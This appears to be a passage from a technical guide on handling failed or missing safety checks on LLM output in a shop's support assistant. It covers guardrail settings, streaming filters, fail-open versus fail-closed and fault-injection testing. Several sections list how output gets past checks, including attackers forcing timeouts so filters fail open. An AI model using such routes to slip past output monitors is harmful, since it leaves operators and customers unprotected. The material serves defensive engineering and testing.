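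People in the same thread also complained that false triggers locked them out of a model they had been using, and one suspected OpenAI of testing different models on customers without telling them. Nobody in the thread offered proof of such tests, but people will readily suspect them if a product sometimes changes models without notice.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.6, later in 2026. When a request needs an additional safety check, Codex shows a notice that this may take extra time. The user can wait for the original model or retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable and doesn't use the additional check. OpenAI states that Codex won't silently switch models through this control. If the original model's answer fails the check, the user gets only a fixed notice.

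This approach lets the model the user picked answer unless she decides otherwise, but it adds a delay. It suits programmers, who know what they lose with a weaker model. The shop's customer has no basis for choosing, so the shop would have to choose for her.

In February, OpenAI planned to switch from judging accounts to checking single requests in most cases. With GPT-5.6, a high volume of risky requests can still lead to extra checks on everything the account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. These checks are temporary, but new risky activity extends them.

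### Trusted access

Both companies also offer a way to avoid false alarms by checking the person instead of the text. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why with the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer may want to fix the flaws and an attacker may want to exploit them, and no classifier can tell the two apart if the words are the same. Under OpenAI's scheme, individuals verify their identity and companies can apply for access for whole teams. These users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies.

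Anthropic has similar programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but they don't cover every model. Opus 5.5 isn't available in the cybersecurity programme, although organizations that already use Opus 4.8 through it can get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions.

Verification has its own drawbacks. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user objected to having to provide a government ID and a video selfie on top of paying 2,400 dollars a year. The complaint is reasonable when a false alarm led to the verification, because the user has to give up personal data to correct someone else's mistake. The biology programmes are also aimed at organizations, which leaves out independent researchers and students. Verified users can still turn malicious or lose control of their accounts, so the companies can relax their classifiers for these users but can't safely remove all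 checks.

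## How unchecked output gets through

The fallback steps described so far work only if a check rejects an output and the system acts on the rejection. Sometimes the check never runs, or the system ignores the rejection, and the customer gets the model's text as if it had passed. A customer who reads a friendly reply with the driver's phone number in it has no reason to report a fault, so the shop usually has to find these failures in its logs.

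| Route | What the log shows | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Check set to log only | A rejection, then a normal delivery | A mode called "monitor", "detect" or "annotate" |
| Exception caught and ignored | An error or nothing, then a delivery | No verdict on the reply |
| Last rejected attempt returned | Several rejections, then a delivery | The delivered text matches the last rejected one |
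| Check timed out | A timeout or nothing, then a delivery | A check that lasted exactly as long as its time limit |
| Path without the check | Only a delivery | No record of any check |
| Text shown before the check finished | A delivery, then a rejection | The rejection is later than the first text on screen |

### How each route arises

A log-only setting, such as noop in Guardrails AI, is a problem if someone leaves it on after testing. API7's gateway, AISIX, has a similar monitor mode. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, this mode logs "guardrail in monitor mode observed a violation; not blocking" at the "info" level, which many teams leave out of their alerts. In a sample response in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, a filter detected code that matches a public repository but did not block it, so `detected` is true, `filtered` is false, and the stop code is an ordinary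 "stop".

A few lines of code are enough to ignore an exception:

```
try:
    check(reply)          # raises an error if the reply fails
except Exception:
    log("check failed")
send(reply)
```

Unchecked output gets through when a check rejects a reply by raising an exception and the program catches it, logs it and sends the reply anyway. The same thing happens if the check crashes, and a log line that reads "check failed" could mean either that the check rejected the reply or that it crashed. Catching the exception is correct, but the code that catches it has to choose a different reply.

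The retry loop can have a similar bug:

```
for attempt in range(3):
    reply = model.write(prompt)
    if check(reply):
        break
send(reply)
```

If the check rejects all three attempts, the loop ends and `reply` still holds the third one. For the drain question with the original prompt, this happens 53.7 per cent of the time, and the third answer is almost certainly unsafe. Including the unsafe answers that the check misses, 75.8 per cent of the customers who ask would get unsafe advice, compared with 22.3 per cent without the bug and 90 per cent without any check. The check would still seem to be working well, because the log would show one correct rejection after another.

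When a check times out, the program gets no verdict, and what happens next depends on the code around the check. If AISIX releases text because of a timeout, it records a tag such as `lakera_timeout`, which names the service that timed out. If a request bypasses two checks, only the first tag appears.

A path with no check is the hardest route to find, because a check that never ran usually leaves no record. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published a list of design principles for secure systems. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarizes one of them, complete mediation, as requiring a check on every access to every object. For the shop, this means checking every text before it reaches a customer, including texts from the error handler and the "regenerate answer" button.

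Gateways have gaps of this kind too:

- AISIX doesn't screen files that pass through it, and its usage records don't mark the gap.
- A check attached to one model in AISIX doesn't run when a request names a group that contains the model. A team that creates such a group to add a fallback model loses the check unless it also attaches it to the group.
- LiteLLM by default doesn't send tool calls to Bedrock for checking, so the arguments of a refund go unexamined.
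- LiteLLM also sends Bedrock only the model's answer by default. A policy that compares answers with a source text has nothing to compare them with, and never blocks anything.

In the last case, the check is switched on and reports no violations, which looks just like a month of perfect answers.

An upgrade can also remove a check. AISIX used to scan the model's private reasoning on three kinds of route, but no longer does. A rule that once blocked responses because of a term in that reasoning now lets them through.

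The shop can search for all six routes at once by comparing two records. The code that puts text on the customer's screen logs a fingerprint of each text, such as a keyed hash, and the check logs a fingerprint of each text it approves. Every text shown should match either an earlier approval or a canned response. If the shop showed 10,000 replies in a day, and 9,480 match an approval and 490 are canned responses, the other 30 need an explanation. The comparison won't catch a reply whose check timed out if the program records the timeout as an approval.

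### Showing text while the check runs

When the shop streams a reply, the program has to decide when to show each chunk of text. If it runs the check in the background, the reply about the parcel might go like this:

1. The first chunk, "Your parcel is with our driver", arrives. The program shows it and sends a copy to the check.
2. The second chunk, "Daniel, on 555 0142,", arrives while the check is still reading the first. The program shows it too.
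3. The third chunk, "and should reach you", appears on screen. The check gets to the second chunk and finds the phone number.
4. The program stops the stream before "by six".

The customer now has the number she wasn't supposed to get, but not the delivery time she asked for.

The alternative is to hold each chunk back until it passes the check. The check also has to run on neighbouring chunks together. If one chunk ended in "555" and the next began with "0142", checking them separately would miss the phone number.

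Amazon Bedrock can scan each part of a streamed response before or after sending it. In the default synchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock holds back one or more chunks at a time and scans them before release. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a violation. AWS warns that the customer may see inappropriate text before then. Bedrock also can't mask personal data in asynchronous mode.

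| Setting | When the customer sees text | What she sees if there is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | In pieces, after each scan | Only the pieces already cleared |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Immediately | Everything sent before the scan found it |
| LiteLLM, buffered (default) | All at once, after one scan | Only the block message |
| LiteLLM, end of stream | Immediately | The whole reply, then the block message |
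| LiteLLM, sampled | Immediately, with a pause for each scan | Everything sent before the scan found it |
| Microsoft, default | In pieces, after each scan | Only the pieces already cleared |
| Microsoft, asynchronous | Immediately | Up to about 1,000 characters after the violation |

LiteLLM calls its end-of-stream setting "detect-and-log, not prevention". Its sampled setting scans at every fifth chunk by default, and can run the scans in the background to avoid pauses. Each scan covers all the text so far, so the 20 scans of a 100-chunk reply process 10.5 times as much text as a single scan at the end. Bedrock charges for each scan.

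Microsoft's *Content filtering* says the asynchronous filter trades safety for speed. When the filter finds a violation, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The parcel reply is 80 characters long, so the customer could read all of it before any signal arrived. In 2024 the filter was a preview for approved customers, but Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as available to all. Microsoft recommends it for uses such as internal developer tools and creative writing, and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

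The signals are also easy to misread. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, the stop code "stop" arrives before the last verdict on the text, so a program that stops reading there never receives it. In another, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The first verdict on a stretch of about 990 characters reports no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. A second verdict on the same stretch flags protected text and sets `filtered` to true, but only after the lyrics have gone out.

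Developers may switch modes for reasons unrelated to safety. AI SDK's troubleshooting guide *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* includes a tip from users to fix slow streaming by changing the filter from default to asynchronous. Following the tip also changes what customers can see before a check has finished.

The shop's replies are short, so it should hold back the whole text and show a "writing" symbol for a few seconds. For long replies, the program needs a limit on how much text it holds. AISIX has a default limit of 262,144 bytes and rejects a response that exceeds it. The operator can have AISIX release the text unscanned instead, but AISIX doesn't record this as a bypass.

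### Withdrawing text the customer has read

When developers use the asynchronous filter, Microsoft advises them to remove flagged text that is already on screen. The shop has to do this itself, since the text is in its own web page or app. But the shop can't recall a text message or an e-mail, and it can't take back a reply that another program has already acted on.

Removing the text does not make the customer forget it. She may have rung Daniel or taken a screenshot, and a screen reader may have spoken the number aloud. If she has just read that an acidic cleaner will clear her drain and then watches the answer disappear, she may think the website has a fault and follow the advice anyway. The shop should put a correction in its place:

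```
We removed our last answer because it may have been unsafe. Please
don't follow it. If you have already mixed products, leave the room,
get fresh air and call poison control.
```

If the withdrawn answer stays in the conversation history, it can cause further rejections, as rejected text can after a retry. If the shop deletes it, the model will lack the context to answer if the customer asks, "What was unsafe about it?" The shop can avoid both problems by replacing the answer with a short note to the model, such as "The customer saw an answer that recommended a second cleaning product. We withdrew it." The shop should also log when the answer appeared and disappeared, so that staff can tell whether they need to contact her.

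### When the check can't run

A checking service can be down, overloaded or too slow. Running the check again is usually safe because it has no side effects, such as issuing a second refund. If there is still no verdict, the system must either fail open and release the output or fail closed and withhold it.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering", so the filter fails open. The response has status 200 and contains the model's text, along with an error object with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. Developers who want to fail closed have to withhold the text themselves when it is present. Microsoft used to document the field that contains the error as `content_filter_result`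 and now documents it as `content_filter_results`. A program that checks the wrong field finds no error and releases the reply.

Other products let teams choose whether to fail open. WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* describes a setting, "Passthrough on Error", that lets requests and responses skip the check when Bedrock is unavailable. WSO2's examples leave it off. LiteLLM fails the request if it can't reach Bedrock. AISIX let requests through by default until version 0.11.0 and now blocks them. For most types of check, AISIX has separate settings for requests and responses, so a team could fail open on customers' questions and closed on the model's answers.

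OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends failing closed for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. The developer's system should review each tool call before it runs, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and run nothing when review is unavailable. The case for failing closed is stronger for actions than for text because an action may be irreversible. The shop should apply the same rule to its refund tool, even if it doesn't apply it to chat replies.

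Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles from 1975 is fail-safe defaults. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005) quotes their definition, "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", and their credit to E. Glaser, who suggested the idea in 1965. The default is no access, and the system grants access only when a stated condition holds. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to information in computers, but the principle carries over easily to releasing a reply:

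```
approved = False
try:
    approved = (check(reply) == "pass")
except Exception as error:
    log(error)
send(reply if approved else canned_response)
```

Here a rejection, a crash, an empty result and an unknown word all lead to the canned response. This also makes programming errors easier to notice. If a developer misspells "pass", none of the model's replies go out and the shop hears about it within minutes. If the code blocked only on "reject" and the developer misspelled that, every reply would go out, including the rejected ones, and nobody would notice.

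### The Fail-Safe Union

Many systems use several checks, and one may fail while the others still work. Handschuh and colleagues describe a pattern for handling this called Fail-Safe Union. The designer ranks the possible outcomes by strictness, and each check can make the final outcome stricter but never looser. If a check returns no result, the system treats that as a reason for caution.

Their example is a program that decides whether to release, hold or block payments:

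1. Ordinary rules read the amount and the account. They block payments to a blocked account and hold any payment above 5,000 francs.
2. A model reads the stated purpose, such as "the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back", and also gives one of the three verdicts.
3. If the model's call fails, or its answer isn't one of the three words, the program records "hold" as the model's verdict.
4. The strictest verdict wins, and the program names the check or checks that gave it.

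Until the model returns an answer, the program holds every payment that the rules don't block. Handschuh and colleagues point out one gap in the sample program. The rules return no verdict on a payment without an amount, and the model alone could release it, so the rules need a cautious default too.

Some systems built for a hackathon approved output when the check itself failed. One recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the judge, and another recorded "clean" when the reply wasn't valid JSON. A single mistake of this kind removes the guarantee that output has been checked, because the system treats a missing or unreadable verdict as approval.

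One entry in the hackathon tested a small model and code checks, separately and together, on 500 invented invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. The model alone paid 178 of the bad invoices and the code alone paid 89. When either one could hold an invoice, the system paid none of the bad ones, but it held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In an earlier blind run, before the team had added some of its checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices, compared with 337 for the model alone and 174 for the code alone. Handschuh and colleagues took these numbers from the entrants' files and didn't rerun the tests. The figures support combining checks that look at different things, but they don't show how the combination performs during an outage.

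Each added check makes the pattern reject more good replies. If each check wrongly rejects 3 per cent of good replies and their errors are independent, two checks reject 5.9 per cent and five reject 14.1 per cent. The chance that at least one check is down grows in the same way. The pattern therefore suits decisions in which a wrong "hold" does much less harm than a wrong "release" and a person can resolve the hold later. Handschuh and colleagues advise against it where the strict outcome is itself harmful, such as withholding an emergency call. For the same reason, an outage of the output check should never stop the shop's crisis message.

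### What failing open and failing closed cost

Suppose the shop generates 100,000 replies, 0.44 per cent of them unsafe before any check, and the check is unavailable for 100 of them. If outages happen at random, those 100 include 100 × 0.0044 = 0.44 unsafe replies on average. Failing open releases all 100, while failing closed blocks the unsafe replies but also withholds about 99.6 good ones.

On these numbers, failing open looks reasonable. The 100,000 replies contain 440 unsafe ones, and a check that misses 10 per cent of them would let about 44 through even if it always ran. The outage adds less than 1 per cent to that number. If a canned response does neither good nor harm, failing open does more good than harm as long as one unsafe reply does less than about 226 times (99.56 / 0.44) as much harm as one good reply does good.

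But outages are often not random. A check may time out because a reply is long or a customer has pasted in a huge document. An attacker who discovers this can ask for long replies, or flood the service with requests until the check stops responding. Suppose 40 of the 100 unchecked replies go to such an attacker and half of those are unsafe. Failing open then releases 20.3 unsafe replies instead of 0.44, and the break-even ratio falls from 226 to about 4. The attacker can also repeat the attack, so the outage rate from an ordinary month is a poor predictor of the next month's rate.

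If the system fails closed, an attacker can instead block the assistant's replies to everyone by overloading the check. Customers would notice quickly and could still call the service line.

The average also doesn't show how serious a single reply can be. Even if outages are random, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one unsafe reply goes out among the 100. If the reply contains a driver's work number, the shop can apologize and give him a new one, but a reply that tells a customer to add acid to bleach may well do more harm than 226 prompt answers about parcels do good. At the same rate, a shop that serves more customers will also send more unsafe replies, and the harm to each person will be just as great.

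Handschuh and colleagues describe a variant of their pattern, the rule floor, in which the system falls back on simple rules when the model doesn't respond, and records that it didn't respond. During an outage, the shop's code could withhold every reply that mentions a cleaning product or contains a phone number, and release the rest. Suppose this withholds 10 of the shop's 100 replies, containing 0.40 of the expected 0.44 unsafe ones. The shop would then withhold 9.6 good replies instead of 99.6 and release 0.04 unsafe ones. The rules would probably do worse under attack, since an attacker can ask about dangers that the shop didn't think to list. If the rate of timeouts suddenly rises, the shop should therefore withhold every reply until the check works again.

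## Combining the steps and testing the fallback path

One reply can fail several checks at once. The parcel reply might arrive inside a markdown fence, run over 60 characters and contain Daniel's number. If the shop redacts the number and then retries because of the length, the redaction is wasted, since the new reply may contain the number again. The shop therefore needs a single procedure that covers all its checks.

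### One ordered procedure

For each output, the program does the following:

1. It reads the stop code, to find refusals and truncated text.
2. It parses the text, makes any safe repair by code and validates the result against the schema.
3. It runs the safety check on the whole reply.
4. It searches for personal data, redacts what it finds and runs all the checks again.

After any retry, the new output starts again at step 1. An earlier safety verdict doesn't carry over because the new output may be missing something important, for example a warning the model cut when shortening the reply to fit the schema. The safety check comes before redaction because removing a phone number doesn't make dangerous advice safe.

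| What went wrong | First action | Retry limit | Last resort | What the customer learns | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text doesn't parse | Remove any fence, then validate | 2, with feedback | Notice built from the database | Parcel status | Raw output and each repair |
| Field breaks the schema | Repair by code if only one correction is possible | 2, with feedback | Same notice | Parcel status | Field, rule, attempt number |
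| Output stops at the token limit | Retry with a higher limit | 1 | Same notice | Parcel status | Stop code, tokens used |
| Order record lacks a fact | Accept "insufficient evidence" | 0 | Fixed text | Which fact is missing | Missing field |
| Model or vendor refuses | Ask a second model | 0 on the first model | Canned response | The assistant couldn't answer | Category, model that answered |
| Unsafe content | Retry with a stricter prompt | 1 | Canned response with a way to reach staff | The assistant couldn't answer | Rejected text, with restricted access |
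| Personal data | Redact, then check again | 0 | Canned response | The shop can't share the details | Type and position of each detail |
| Check gives no verdict | Run the check again | 0 | Canned response | The assistant is unavailable | Cause and length of the outage |
| Tool may have acted | Look up the result | 0 | Member of staff | Staff are looking into it | Idempotency key and time |

Most rows start with the step that uses the least compute and could still work. Removing a code fence, for example, takes no model call. The retry limit is zero when retrying the same model can't help, as with a missing fact, or could do damage, as with a refund that may already have gone through.

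The limits apply to each failure separately, so the shop also needs a limit on the total number of calls. A reply that failed the schema twice and then the safety check once would take four calls, or 16 seconds at four seconds each. If the shop allows only three calls, no customer waits more than 12 seconds for the model.

### Choosing the last resort

A deterministic program is a good last resort when it can produce an acceptable result without the model. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, describe one such case, a system that plans how to restore electricity after an outage. Ordinary code lists the actions possible in the current state of the network, such as repairing a line, and shortlists the most promising. One model combines the shortlisted actions into plans, a simulator runs each plan, and a second model chooses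 among them.

If the choosing model returns invalid JSON or picks a plan that doesn't exist, code takes the plan with the highest score:

score = *λ*₁*L* + *λ*₂*N* − *λ*₃*V* − *λ*₄*I*

Here *L* is the restored load weighted by priority, *N* is the number of critical loads restored, and *V* and *I* measure violations of the voltage and line limits. The operator sets the four weights. If the planning model fails instead, code builds the plans from the shortlist. The system carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, and in the simulated network it undoes any action that breaks a limit. The fallback may choose a mediocre plan, but it still restores some power, and its choice goes through the same physical checks as a model's.

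A fallback can choose at random and still be safe if every option is safe. *REASONING COMPILER* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2025) uses models to suggest changes to make a program run faster. When all the suggestions are invalid, an ordinary search method picks the next change. Every permitted change leaves the program's results the same, so a poor choice only wastes time.

The drain question has no such default, because no code can list the safe answers and no simulator can test them. The power system can use its highest-scoring plan because the score comes from a simulation of the network, but the shop's only score comes from the check that has just rejected the answer.

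A person is the right last resort when the decision depends on something only a person knows or can judge. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner called KnowNo, in which a model scores possible actions for an instruction that may be ambiguous. KnowNo keeps every action that scores above a threshold, which its designers set using examples with known answers. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user which one she meant. The shop's refund case is similar, because staff can look up the payment and decide what to do. The shop still needs fixed text for the night, when no staff are available.

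### One day of 100,000 replies

Suppose the shop generates 100,000 replies a day. The rates below are made up, and the shop would replace them with its own. At first it has no code repairs and sends a canned response after every safety rejection.

The schema check rejects 6,000 replies. The first retry repairs 80 per cent of them, and the second repairs half of the rest.

| | Calls | Repaired | Still failing | Calls per repair |
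|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retry | 6,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 1.25 |
| Second retry | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 2 |
| Total | 7,200 | 5,400 | 600 | 1.33 |

The safety check rejects another 1,000 replies. If 40 per cent of those rejections are correct, 600 customers lose a good answer. If the check misses 10 per cent of unsafe replies, as assumed before, it caught 400 of about 444 and missed about 44.

Here is what five changes would do:

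| Change | Assumption | More good answers | Change in calls | More unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third schema retry | Repairs 25% | 150 | +600 | About 0 |
| Removing fences by code | Repairs 30% of schema failures | 0–180 | −1,800 to −2,160 | About 0 |
| Looser safety threshold | Halves false alarms, doubles misses | 300 | 0 | 44 |
| Second check on rejected replies | Clears 80% of false alarms and 5% of unsafe replies | 480 | +1,000, to the check | 20 |
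| One retry with a stricter prompt | Half end in a useful answer | 500 | +1,000 | 12 |

The last row also assumes that 30 per cent of the new replies generated after the 400 correct rejections are unsafe, and that the check misses a tenth of those. On these numbers, the stricter retry saves the most answers and adds about 42 good ones for each unsafe one, compared with 24 for the second check and 7 for the looser threshold. The ranking would change if the stricter prompt produced mostly evasive replies, so the shop has to measure how often it does before relying on the ranking.

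Removing fences saves the most calls. The assumed 30 per cent is close to the 29 per cent in Verma's data. Removing fences may not rescue any answers, though, because a reply whose only fault is a fence is easy to fix on a retry.

A third schema retry is the weakest option. It takes four calls per repair, and without it, customers who asked about a parcel still get a notice with its status from the database. When the safety check rejects a good answer, the customer gets only an apology. The shop should therefore work on its safety check first, even though schema failures are six times as common as safety rejections.

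The schema numbers also apply only to an ordinary day. If an update to the model made 60,000 replies fail in a way that retries couldn't fix, two retries each would add 120,000 calls. Brooker (2022) warns in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that overload often triggers retries, which then make the overload worse. The shop can limit retries across all customers, for example by going straight to the last resort whenever retries exceed 20 per cent of recent requests.

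### The case against fallbacks

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks for critical failures. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why with an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which the web servers read from a cache of recent answers. If the cache failed, each server queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the queries locked up the database. The whole website went down, and fulfilment centres worldwide stopped because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

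Testing one server with a broken cache wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it occurred only when many servers failed together. AWS adds that a fallback can fail too, and that a bug in it may go unnoticed until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. It also asks why anyone would keep the normal path if the fallback were more reliable.

The shop could repeat Amazon's mistake with its canned response, because even though the text itself can't fail, it sends customers to a service line that can. If the check goes down for an hour and the shop fails closed, about 4,200 customers read "Please call our service line". If one in ten does, the line gets 420 calls within the hour.

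AWS prefers to make the normal path more reliable, and the shop should do that where it can. A structured-output mode prevents fences, and filling in the status field from the database removes one source of errors. But no vendor guarantees that its model will never refuse, run out of tokens or give dangerous advice. Even if 99.9 per cent of replies passed every check, 100 customers a day would still need a fallback. Unlike Amazon's, the shop's fallback replaces a reply that has already failed a check, so a plain notice can be worse than the average reply and still be an improvement.

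The argument about hidden bugs applies most to steps that rarely run. The shop's retries run 7,200 times a day, so a bug in them would show up quickly, but the path for an outage of the check may run once a year. A rarely used path can also start running often when the model changes. Tang and colleagues never needed their fallback with GPT-4o mini or o1-mini, but needed it in 10.5 and 17.2 per cent of steps with two small open models. These models are old, but a team that switches to a cheaper model today could see a similar increase.

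If a fallback is essential, AWS advises running it as often as possible in production. The shop could answer one parcel question in a thousand with the database notice even when the model's reply passed. Those customers would get a plainer but still correct answer. The shop shouldn't test "Our assistant couldn't answer" this way, because it would deprive customers of help.

### Testing by deliberate failure

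Testing the other paths requires causing failures deliberately. In Chowdhury and Li's tests on their largest network, the models returned no invalid output, so the fallback for invalid output never ran. The 100 per cent success rate reflects well on the models but doesn't show that the fallback works.

The shop can replace the model with a small program that returns prepared text, and run four tests:

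1. **Known bad outputs.** The program returns a fenced reply, one with 94 characters, one with a phone number split across two chunks, one that recommends acid after bleach, and a refusal in prose. Each should trigger the first action in its row of the table.
2. **No check.** The tester stops the checking service, then slows it down past its time limit, then has it return nonsense. The customer should get the canned response in all three cases.
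3. **No retries left.** The program returns a bad reply every time. The tester counts the calls and confirms that the last rejected reply doesn't go out.
4. **The customer's view.** The tester reads the website, the phone notification and the e-mail, and checks the refund account. A log entry that reads "replaced" doesn't prove that the customer saw the replacement.

Random failures make it hard to compare two versions of a system. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which studies switching between model providers mid-conversation, uses a fixed list of failures instead. For each of 150 conversations, the list names the turn at which the provider fails and the provider that takes over, so both systems get the same failures. The failures are timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors. They happen at the last question, which the new provider can answer only with the earlier context. The shop's tests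 should likewise include a customer who asks "And when will it get here?" in her fourth message.

Outages are often easier to handle than plausible but false data. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, injected faults into systems that work out the sales tax on invented invoices. Every arrangement of agents coped with timeouts and with the loss of a shared tool. One did 16 points better than without the fault, perhaps because the restart gave it a second attempt. But a single false record that matched the schema made every arrangement less accurate. The shop should therefore also feed in a reply that matches the schema but is wrong, such as "delivered" for a parcel still in transit, which only the database comparison would catch.

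A test can also fail to test what the tester intended. Suppose the refund tool reports success without paying. The agent may look up the account before it tells the customer in one run, look only afterwards in another, and never look in a third. A tester who counts all three as the same failure can't tell whether the agent ignored the evidence or never had it in time. *SSCBench* (2026) found that such distinctions materially affect the results across 1,191 runs with injected faults. The test record should therefore include what the agent read and when it read it.

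### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt pass rate | On the raw output, before any repair | A model update or a bad prompt |
| Repairs | Separately for code and for each retry | A limit that is too high or too low |
| Last resorts | By type of failure | An outage, or a new kind of request |
| False alarms | Staff read a sample of rejected replies | A check that has become too strict |
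| Misses | Staff read a sample of released replies | A check that has become too lenient |
| Results by group | All of the above by language and type of user | A fault that affects few people |

Samani and Atkeson stress recording the model's output before anything else acts on it. In the blocks study, the share of valid first plans measures how well the model does on its own, while the share after revision measures how well the whole loop does. A team that stored only the final plans would not notice if the model got worse.

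The type of failure matters when models grade other models. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), which describes such a system, reports 414 failures in the grading process, of which 53 per cent were blocks by a vendor's content policy and 45 per cent were JSON that didn't parse. The system retried or rerouted these calls and logged them separately, because scoring them as zero would have penalised the tested models for the grader's faults.

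Misses are the hardest to count because they are rare. The shop released about 98,400 replies from the model that day, 44 of them unsafe. If staff read 500 at random, they have an 80 per cent chance of finding no unsafe replies. Even if they found none, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the shop had released up to about 590.

Sampling risky topics heavily and correcting for it afterwards is more efficient. Suppose 2,000 of the released replies concern cleaning products and contain 40 of the misses. If staff read a random 400 of these replies, they will find 8 misses on average. Each miss had a one-in-five chance of being selected, so it counts as five, which gives the right total of 40. Staff also need to read a few replies on other topics to discover new dangers.

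The shop can't use the check itself in place of the staff. Indukuri and Agrawal used the same code to remove foreign cloud services from résumés and to count those that remained. The count was always zero, and they warn that this result is not evidence that the removal worked.

A single pass rate hides faults that these measures would reveal. Suppose there are 95,000 replies in English and 5,000 in Polish, and 94 per cent of first attempts in each language pass the schema check. If a new prompt raises the English rate to 96.3 per cent and lowers the Polish rate to 50 per cent, the overall rate is still about 94 per cent.

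Output that always parses can still have more serious faults. In one comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026), two models diagnosed unusual sensor readings, and their output parsed every time. But in 20 safety-critical cases among 1,600 diagnoses, the model reported low or medium severity even though the sensors' anomaly score was high. The paper recommends comparing the reported severity with the anomaly score and escalating automatically when they disagree.

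A broken check can raise the safety pass rate. If a crash counts as a pass, the shop's rate goes from 99 to 100 per cent, which looks like an improvement. The shop should set an alarm for too few rejections as well as too many. It normally has about 42 safety rejections an hour, so a busy hour with none almost certainly means the check has stopped working.
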